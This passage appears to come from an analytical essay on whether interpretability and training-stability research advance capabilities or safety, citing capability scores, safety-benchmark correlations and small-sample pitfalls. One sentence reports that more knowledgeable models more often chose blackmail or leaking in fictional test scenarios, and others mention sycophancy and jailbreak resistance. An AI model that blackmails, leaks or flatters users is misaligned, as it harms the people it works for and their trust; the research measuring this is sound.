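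Capability gains can both improve and reduce safety. A stability fix that allows a larger model may produce one that makes fewer careless mistakes, which could count as a safety benefit, but the same model may be more dangerous if misused. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that one might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. A counting rule that credits diagnostics with the better behaviour of larger models must also count the greater danger against them.

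### Rules for a funder, a publisher and a historian

A funder deciding on a grant needs to apply the counterfactual rule to that grant. She should count the grant itself as the spending, and count only the gains that would come sooner because of it. The costs and results of earlier circuit research serve only as evidence for a forecast. If she funds people instead of projects, such as through fellowships, the community rule gives her a useful starting list.

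When a laboratory decides whether to publish a finding, what it spent on the research doesn't matter, because that money is already gone. The decision depends on how soon others would have found the same thing, how much it would help them build models, and how much it would help them check models. By that standard, QK-Clip deserved more thought before publication than most papers about circuits.

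A historian dividing credit for what happened should say which definition of interpretability she is using and split joint credit so that the shares add up. The object rule suits a history of how looking inside networks changed engineering, and the method rule suits a history of reverse engineering. Neither requires her to guess what would have happened otherwise, although a good history will discuss it. The figures from Mosbach and colleagues suit this purpose. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the field in their graph, 22 were highly influenced by some interpretability or analysis work. In their survey, 31% of respondents thought such work unimportant for engineering large language models, which was the highest share for any of the five areas and the area closest to training stability.

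### Measuring the effect on general capability

One could try to avoid the argument over labels by measuring a method's effect on a model. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends the spillover test for this, which Hendrycks also described in the forum discussion. It reports, for example, that more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but that some methods improve detection without raising accuracy.

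Ren and colleagues provide a better yardstick for general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and calculated the direction in which the models differed most:

capability score = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₁₂v₁₂

Here bᵢ is a model's rescaled result on test i, and vᵢ is the weight of that test in the direction. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Llama-3 70B scored 4.58.

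The researchers then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, and found that they did on about half of them. The rank correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but −31% for resistance to a collection of human-written jailbreaks and −67% for resistance to flattering the user. The correlation also depended on the metric. Two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1%.

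These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what any single method does. The score could show this if someone calculated it for the same model with and without the method. In a simplified version with four tests, each weighted 0.5, a method that raises every rescaled result by 0.1 raises the capability score by 0.2. This comparison could distinguish a steering technique that changes one behaviour from one that makes the model generally better, without anyone having to decide whether either counts as interpretability.

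A before-and-after test of benchmark scores would miss much of what this dispute is about. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it has no well-established benchmarks. More fundamentally, the test would give the paper on induction heads a capability effect of zero because the paper reported a discovery about models, not a method for improving them, yet H3 and Hyena followed from it. Stability diagnostics can save compute without changing the finished model's scores. If one model needed three training attempts and another needed one, their scores may be identical although the first cost three times as much. To capture that difference, the test would have to include failed runs and hold the total compute fixed.

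Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and measured general knowledge with the MMLU and GPQA exams. To test whether a safety score adds information beyond knowledge, they ranked the models on the safety score, an outside outcome and knowledge. They then subtracted what the knowledge ranking predicted from each of the other two rankings and correlated the remainders. None of the three safety scores they tested this way had a detectable link with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, the method could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so it could easily have missed weaker links.

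Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Anyone who tests an interpretability method on only a few models could therefore find or miss a capability effect by chance.

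General knowledge also had a mixed relationship with safety. Models that knew more did better at the customer-service tasks (+0.60) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Wang and colleagues warn that their exams measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use, so a method that improved only planning or tool use would appear not to improve capabilities.

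*EvalSafetyGap* comes closer to a real test of an intervention. It proposes, as future work, increasing one kind of training in planned steps within a fixed family of models and recording how safety and the training target each respond. It reports no data on this. The equivalent for stability diagnostics would be to give the activation statistics to some teams and withhold them from others, then compare the total compute each team needed to reach the same loss, including failed runs. This would be feasible at small scale, and it would replace the guess about what the diagnostics are worth with a measurement. It would not measure d, because circuit research would still exist for both groups.
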